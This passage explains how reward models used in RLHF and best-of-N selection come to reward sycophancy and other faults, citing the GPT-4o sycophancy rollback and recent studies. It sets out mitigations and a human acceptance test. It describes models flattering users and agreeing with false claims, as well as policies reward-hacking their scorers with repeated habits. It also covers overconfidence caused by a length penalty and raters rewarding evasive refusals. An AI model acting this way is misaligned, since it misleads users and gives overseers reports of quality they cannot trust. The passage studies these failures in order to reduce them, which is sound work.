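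Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs data scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If developers add the two signals, the flattering answer wins once the thumbs data has more than a third of the main reward's weight. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights.

The problem got through testing because OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was "the wrong call".

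The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer before acting on it.

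OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT's memory of a user can sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta study later tested something similar by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

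### Why people rate flattery highly

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to see how such answers affect people.

Their 2025 preprint describes two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, then read an AI answer that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o.

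| Effect of the sycophantic answer, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and described it as objective and fair. A thumbs-up or a high rating from them would therefore reward an answer that had made them less willing to repair a relationship.

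The experiments don't show how flattery compares with balanced advice. In the conversations about real conflicts, the researchers instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked being told off. Others may have been in the right, because the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts. Each person also saw only one kind of answer, so nobody chose between the two as a rater would. The imagined disputes give clearer evidence of harm, because outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong, but the participants had no personal stake in them.

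### When raters want different things

Raters disagree on many questions of style, so there is no single preference to learn. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer to a certain kind of question and 40% prefer a detailed one. The Bradley-Terry rule converts this into a score gap of 0.41 in favour of the short answer. If the drafts include both kinds, best-of-N gives everyone the short one.

A user can avoid this by saying what they want, but only if the reward model scores answers by how well they fit the request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with 1,097 sets of four answers that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a request that it suited better than the other three. In a set defining armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, while a long, casual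 one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer from the four 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though the requests stated the preference, which many real users never do. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, though, and people checked only a 20% sample, so real requests could be easier or harder to judge.

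OpenAI similarly wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the model's single default personality can't suit every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

A rater may also judge differently from day to day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could change which answers raters prefer. For instance, strained raters might favour answers that open with strong emotional validation.

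If such changes were random, they would average out as the dataset grew. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error of a 50% preference is 1.6 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is 0.16. But if workload moved every rater 5 points in the same direction, the error would still be 5 points in the larger dataset. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal this error, because they would all have shifted together.

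This hypothesis has a plan for testing it, but nobody has yet shown the effect in preference data. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less is known about people who compare ordinary answers. Public datasets rarely record how long raters had worked or what they had seen before.

### Caution, refusal and the appearance of care

The evidence on refusals is mixed, partly because raters had different instructions. Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's early raters rewarded evasive replies. OpenAI's reviewers, who judged helpfulness separately from safety, tended to find safe-completion answers more helpful than those of a refusal-trained model. People can therefore consider a refusal safe without finding it useful, and asking only which answer is better combines the two judgements. RMGAP can't resolve the disagreement because its safety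 questions are all harmless and its creators removed refusals from the answers.

Raters don't consistently become more cautious when more is at stake. In HH-RLHF, the advantage of the more agreeable answer fell from 12.5 points on low-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes ones, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. A reward model trained only on Arena votes could therefore favour agreement most where a mistake would do the most damage.

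An answer can get a high rating for seeming caring without helping anyone. The US hotline number that some of OpenAI's raters favoured seems caring, but it is no use to a user in Kenya. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic model 6% to 9% higher for moral trust, which covers traits such as being considerate, truthful and well-meaning. The verdict in the answer changed how right people felt in the imagined disputes. A friendlier tone did not, though it did affect their view of the model.

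A judge model can make the same mistake if its rubric equates support with agreement. The Meta researchers asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that challenged the user's position, and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

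They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 such rubrics, one at a time, and on 20 that favoured the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first group and 36.9% with the second, compared with 37.9% for a neutral rubric, and the gap between the two groups ran in the same direction for every value. The researchers had looked for values likely to encourage sycophancy, so these results don't show how common the problem is. With 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased agreement and others reduced it.

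## Reducing drift and testing the fix with people

Stronger selection or training can widen the gap between what the score rewards and what raters want. This widening gap is called *drift*. Developers can reduce it by relying less on the highest scores, correcting the score, or choosing more carefully which answers experts label. Any of these fixes can create a new fault, so developers need to check the results with people.

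### Relying less on the highest scores

The remedy that takes the least computing is to lower N. For the earlier reward model with a blind spot, cutting N from 64 to 13 gives much better answers with about a fifth of the computing. But people have to find the best N by judging the selected answers at several values, because the reward scores don't show where quality peaks. The same N also has to work for every kind of prompt, and the best N for everyday advice may be far too high for hard medical questions.

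A system can also keep N the same and return the top draft less often, which is a form of what Khalaf and colleagues call hedging. For example, it can pick a draft at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/T). Suppose four drafts score 3, 1, 0 and −1. With T set to 2, the user gets the top draft 58% of the time instead of always. This limits the damage if the top draft's score is wrong, but if the score is right, the user gets a worse draft 42% of the time.

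*Regularised* best-of-N keeps the selected drafts close to what the policy usually writes. The cautious rule that Huang, Block and colleagues proposed is one example. Under a KL penalty with β set to 1, a draft that scores 4 points above another gets a probability multiplier about 55 times as large. Under the cautious rule, the multiplier grows linearly above a threshold, so a draft 5 points above the threshold gets a multiplier only 5 times as large as a draft 1 point above it. A wildly overrated draft therefore gains much less under the cautious rule.

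According to Yu and colleagues, accuracy under the cautious rule doesn't fall as N grows, but it seldom beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They think the rule is too conservative because it holds back unusual drafts equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They also mention a method by Jinnai and colleagues whose computation grows with the square of N. Comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons for 16 drafts and about 131,000 for 512.

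### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar drafts

Yu and colleagues propose an alternative called *caution*, which estimates how unfamiliar each draft is and lowers its score accordingly. They train a small network on only typical drafts from the policy to predict the list of numbers that represents an answer in one of the reward model's layers. Its predictions are accurate for familiar answers but poor for unfamiliar ones, so the prediction error measures unfamiliarity. Training the network requires prompts but no ratings.

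The system then subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward model's score. With a multiplier of 0.5, a draft with a score of 2.5 and an error of 3 ends up with 1.0. It loses to a more familiar draft with a score of 1.8 and an error of 0.2, which ends up with 1.7.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each method chose from 512 drafts.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Familiarity alone |
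| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The researchers trained the network only on answers to school maths problems, so the gains on the other two sets are encouraging. But on both of those sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with caution, so the method can limit the damage from a bad score without making the score useful.

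The small network's predictions also have to be fairly inaccurate. Larger versions predicted the reward model's numbers about twice as accurately but chose worse drafts. On GSM8K, 78.4% to 80.2% of their choices were correct, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the small versions. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very good predictor is also accurate on strange answers, so it no longer separates them from ordinary ones.

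Part of the gain may come from checking the answer's format, and everyday advice has no required format to check. Caution lowered the ranking of the wrong answer about David's laundry from 1st to 996th out of 1,000 drafts, and the researchers think this was probably because the answer ignored the required format.

A familiar draft is also not necessarily a good one. If a policy usually flatters its users, a frank correction is unfamiliar, so the method's caution would count against it. The method is therefore better suited to rare faults than to common ones such as sycophancy. Yu and colleagues expect it to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on questions with checkable answers.

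### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, correct the score while reinforcement learning is under way. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers every five training steps, along with their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage and proposes at most one new penalty each time. The habit must appear in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller judge model then checks every new answer against the current list of penalties, and the reward becomes

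reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

If two answers have equal scores but one triggers a penalty, the Bradley-Terry rule gives the penalized answer a 38% chance of winning instead of 50%. A penalty is removed from the list when no sampled answer triggers it.

The researchers tried this on counselling replies and short stories, using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' annotations, and the story reward model on people's choices between stories. The table gives scores on a separate benchmark for each task.

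| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The reward model gave lower scores to the policies trained with penalties, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have kept the worse policies.

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. More than 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that Dynalize had found. A single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, so a rater comparing two answers has no reason to object, and the fault becomes visible only when someone reads many answers together.

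The gains in counselling were uneven. In a comparison of late checkpoints, the score for AI-specific communication rose by 1.14 points, half the total improvement across the benchmark's five categories. Clinical accuracy and competence rose by only 0.19. Judge models grade both benchmarks, so whether clients or readers would notice the difference is still unknown.

The model that writes the penalties could also penalise good habits. For example, many good replies about medicines suggest asking a pharmacist, and the model might penalise that suggestion as repetitive. A person should therefore approve each penalty related to safety. Developers could also use approved penalties in best-of-N by subtracting them from each draft's score before choosing.

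Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. The policy still exploited the new reward model, and evolving penalties still helped.

### Weights that can't reward a known fault

With a rubric, developers can rule out some rewards before training starts. The score that Gaebler and colleagues fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy. A *sign constraint* would have prevented this by requiring the weight on sycophancy to be zero or negative. The rankings may still favour flattery, but the constrained score can't award points for it directly.

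Any such constraint depends on telling sycophancy apart from justified agreement. Gaebler and colleagues' grader compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. Suppose someone writes, "I missed a tablet yesterday, so I'm sure I should take two today." If the model approves, but recommends checking first when the opinion is removed, the grader counts the change as sycophancy. The system therefore has to generate extra answers each time it grades a draft.

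Penalising sycophancy made the trained models substantially less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training. In another test, which used preference labels with a gender bias, ordinary reward models largely copied the bias, while rubric-based ones passed on much less of it.

A constraint on one weight can push the others in the wrong direction. Suppose the rankings follow 0.4 × warmth + 0.2 × sycophancy, and the two traits have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5. If the constraint holds the weight on sycophancy at zero, the best-fitting weight on warmth rises from 0.4 to 0.5 because it now includes some of the reward for sycophancy.

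How much this matters depends on the traits. Changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments shifted the models' political lean but hardly affected their harmfulness. Warmth and sycophancy are probably harder to separate.

### Choosing which answers experts label

Experts can correct a judge model only on the kinds of answers they see. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which answers a developer should send to experts when labels are expensive. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge, perhaps by rewriting its rubric, and then uses the corrected judge to train the policy. Developers often send ordinary drafts, but these seldom include the answers that the judge badly overrates and that training would make common.

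Their solution, *envelope sampling*, starts with all the ways of scoring answers that differ from the current judge's scores by no more than a set amount. Training on each would produce a different policy. For each answer, the method takes the highest probability any of these policies would give it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. The experts label answers drawn from this distribution, which covers any answer that a plausible correction of the judge could make common.

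Of these policies, developers need to train only the one for the current judge. They sample answers from it and randomly discard some, with a higher chance of discarding common answers. With one choice of settings, an answer the policy gives half the time gets a weight of about 1.5, and an answer it gives one time in a million gets a weight of about 20.

The researchers prove that the loss from training on the corrected judge instead of the experts' own ratings is at most

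(1 / 2β) × coverage × error

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. The error is the variance, over the answers chosen for labelling, of the difference between the corrected judge's scores and the experts' scores. Coverage is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under any possible trained policy to its probability of being chosen for labelling. Envelope sampling minimizes this largest ratio.

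They also work through a case with one good answer and many rare bad ones that the judge overrates. Each label corrects the score of just one answer. Suppose 100 bad answers together make up 1% of ordinary drafts. By their theorem, 7,100 labels on ordinary drafts would still leave about a dozen or more bad answers uncorrected, with at least 95% probability. About 1,540 labels from the envelope would correct all 100 with the same probability. If the bad answers were ten times rarer, the 7,100 would rise to about 71,000, while the 1,540 would stay the same.

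Real judges can generalise from a few labels, so both numbers would probably be smaller in practice. Further tests of the method covered writing clinical notes and a controlled sycophancy task. Correcting the judge with labels on ordinary drafts left the reward hacking in place, while labels from the envelope reduced it.

The guarantee depends on the experts' ratings being close to the current judge's, which the researchers say developers typically can't verify. This is a strong assumption, because the most dangerous errors may be those where the judge's ratings differ most from the experts'.

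The special weighting may also matter less for long answers. Any particular answer of several paragraphs has a tiny probability, so with the settings above, all such answers would get nearly the same weight. Envelope sampling would then be almost the same as labelling answers from the policy trained on the uncorrected judge. Labelling those answers is still useful, and the equivalent for best-of-N is to have experts label the winning drafts.

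### When a fix moves the bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that correcting one bias can bring out another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value.

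| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became less accurate, more confident and worse at signalling which answers to trust. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed the same as before training, which means the penalty caused the changes, not reinforcement learning alone.

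The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*. They argue that when training penalizes length, the policy learns other ways to increase its reward. Dropping "I'm not sure" shortens the answer and also removes a hedge, which reward models tend to score lower. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Accuracy might also have fallen because shorter answers left out useful reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

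The penalty was also harsh. At the strongest setting, it subtracted 8 points for 100 extra tokens, enough under the Bradley-Terry rule to move a predicted preference from even odds to near certainty. A milder penalty might do much less harm.

Length can be tied to sycophancy too. Among 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Pushing for shorter answers could therefore favour sycophantic ones, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

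Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible results of a fix by how it affects true quality and the unwanted traits it didn't target.

| True quality | Other unwanted traits stay the same | Another unwanted trait changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Successful fix | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

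The last column counts a change in either direction, so a length penalty that improved quality and also happened to reduce sycophancy would be labeled a "contaminated success", even though most developers would welcome that result. It's therefore important to record whether each trait rose or fell.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed set of answers and counting how often it picks the better one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement of this kind can distinguish a successful fix from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

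A simplified version of their proof uses a score that adds up length, confidence and quality, though only quality matters. The fix removes length from the sum. In the policy's drafts, each trait has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and confidence is unrelated to quality. With the KL penalty β set to 1, training on the original score raises average quality by 1 plus the correlation between length and quality. Training on the fixed score raises it by 1.

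| Policy | Correlation between length and quality | Quality gain before the fix | Quality gain after the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, whose long drafts tend to be worse | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B, whose long drafts tend to be better | +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The same fix helps policy A and harms policy B. The fixed test set has the same answers, scores and quality labels in both cases, so every result computed from it is identical.

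The proof assumes that the test answers differ from the policy's own drafts. This is reasonable for public benchmarks, whose answers usually come from other models. But a developer who stores many drafts from the policy can pick winners with the old score and with the new one, then compare them, and the theorem doesn't apply to that test.

The theorem also shows only that a fixed test set *can* mislead, not how often it does. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models of varying accuracy. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. A fixed test set is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models early, but it isn't enough to approve a fix.

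Classifying a fix also depends on a list of unwanted traits, but some traits are unwanted only in some answers. Extra length, for example, can be padding or a necessary warning. The researchers measure only average changes, so they could miss a problem if half the answers became too cautious and the other half too bold.

A review of 30 published works on reducing reward-model bias found none with enough evidence to establish a successful fix. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, two of them according to the researchers' own retests. Twelve others showed an improvement in the trained or selected answers but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other traits. The remaining 13 didn't measure true quality in those answers. The standard is strict, and many of the twelve fixes may well be worthwhile, but readers can't tell whether they made other traits worse.

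Best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, so a fix for length bias should be judged by the correlation between length and score within each prompt. Zeyu Huang and colleagues had published a correction that fits a smooth curve to scores against length. In a retest, it cut the average strength of the correlation across all prompts together from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers on general requests, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

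The researchers recommend using the corrected reward model in best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning, then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. They also suggest trying at least two policies from different model families and reporting how the correction changes the spread of the scores, which affects reinforcement learning and hedged selection but not plain best-of-N.

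If quality falls, they recommend applying only part of the correction. If a partial version improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no partial version does, the correction has probably removed something useful.

### Testing new answers with people

Developers can turn this advice into an acceptance test for the whole refined system. They should set the prompts, measures and limits before seeing any results.

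1. **Choose new prompts.** None should have played a part in building the score. They should include ordinary requests, high-stakes questions, false claims by users, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.
2. **Generate new answers.** The refined and unrefined systems each answer every prompt. When testing a correction to an existing score, the developer also includes the refined system from before the correction.
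3. **Compare the answers blind.** Raters see the two answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote them, and may call a tie.
4. **Check facts separately.** Different people check the claims in each answer against reliable sources, with enough time to do it. Raters who are judging tone can easily miss a wrong dose.
5. **Measure side effects.** The developer tracks length, stated confidence for right and wrong answers, agreement with false claims, refusals of harmless requests, and unsafe content.
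6. **Repeat at several strengths.** For best-of-N, these might be N = 4, 16 and 64, including the planned value and one above it. For rewriting, they might be one, two and four rounds.

Testing above the planned strength shows how close the system is to the point where quality starts to fall. If raters prefer the answers at N = 16 but not at N = 64, then N = 16 leaves limited room for error, because a small change in the policy or the prompts could move that point.

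Raters may prefer an answer partly because it is longer, as they did with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. If the refined answers are much longer, a 55% win rate could reflect length alone, so the developer should also report the win rate among pairs of similar length.

### How many comparisons the test needs

The number of comparisons depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose a 55% win rate would justify the extra computing. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%, at the 5% significance level, the developer needs

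n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, or *power*. With 780 comparisons, the refined system has to win at least 418, or about 53.5%, for the result to count as significant.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

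The figure of 780 leaves out ties. If raters call a quarter of the pairs equal, the developer needs about 1,040 pairs to get 780 decisions.

The comparisons should also be independent, which is easiest with a different prompt for each one. Suppose five raters judge each of 156 prompts, giving 780 judgements. If judgements of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 780 carry only as much information as about 355 independent judgements.

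Testing several strengths makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. A developer testing four strengths can correct for this by using a 1.25% significance level for each, which raises the number of comparisons needed to about 1,110 per strength.

A sample that is large enough to measure the win rate can still be too small to detect side effects. Suppose refinement raises refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 5%. With 780 harmless prompts, a standard comparison of the two rates would miss the increase about half the time. Ruling out rare unsafe answers takes an even larger sample. If checkers find no unsafe answers among 780, the true rate could still be almost 0.4%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers, all of them safe. An automated filter can help find suspicious answers, but people also need to read a sample of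 the answers it passes.

### Finding the trait that moved a score

When a test fails, the team needs to know what the reward model is rewarding. One way to find out is to use *counterfactual edits*, the kind of single-trait changes that Fein and colleagues made to measure biases. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to suggest which traits to edit. It reads a prompt and two answers, one with a higher score, and lists specific behaviours that might explain the difference. A rewriting step then tests each suggestion in both directions:

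- It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, whose score should rise.
- It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer, whose score should fall.

For example, a reward model might score the friendly but incomplete answer about the missed tablet above the conditional advice, and the explainer might attribute the higher score to the opening reassurance. That explanation has some support if adding the same reassurance to the conditional advice raises its score and removing it from the friendly answer lowers that answer's score.

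The researchers first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then used DPO, treating suggestions that passed both tests as preferred and those that failed at least one as rejected. For one reward model, this training raised the share of a 4-billion-parameter explainer's suggestions that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Over half of the suggestions still failed at least one test, so teams should run the edits instead of trusting the explanations.

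A reward model that scores longer answers higher would pass both tests, because adding a reassuring sentence makes an answer longer and removing it makes the answer shorter. A useful control is to add or remove a neutral sentence of the same length. People should also check that the edit changed nothing else.

He and colleagues also use the explanations to correct the reward model. They take pairs of answers that people have already judged, add the suspicious trait to the losing answer, and train the reward model to still score the winner higher, so that the trait doesn't make up for a worse answer. The corrected reward model then needs the same acceptance test as any other fix.

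### When to stop a release

The team should decide in advance which results will block a release. The table gives a reasonable starting point.

| Result | Action |
| --- | --- |
| The refined system gives seriously unsafe answers where the unrefined one didn't | Stop the release, whatever the win rate |
| Factual accuracy falls by more than the agreed limit | Stop the release and look for traits that hide errors |
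| Raters prefer the unrefined answers | Stop the release and correct the score |
| Scores rise with selection strength but the win rate falls | Reduce N or the number of rewrites, then correct the score |
| Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't | Return to the score and test its response to hedges |
| Agreement with false claims or needless refusals rise beyond the limit | Return to the score and its training data |
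| Scores rise but raters see no difference | Don't pay for the extra computing |

The hardest case is when raters prefer the refined answers but the fact-checkers find more mistakes in them. More ratings of the same kind won't help, so the team needs to change the instructions, give raters time to look things up, or use raters who know the subject.

Once developers have used the test prompts to correct the score, they need new prompts for the next test. Otherwise the system may pass only because they tuned it to those prompts.
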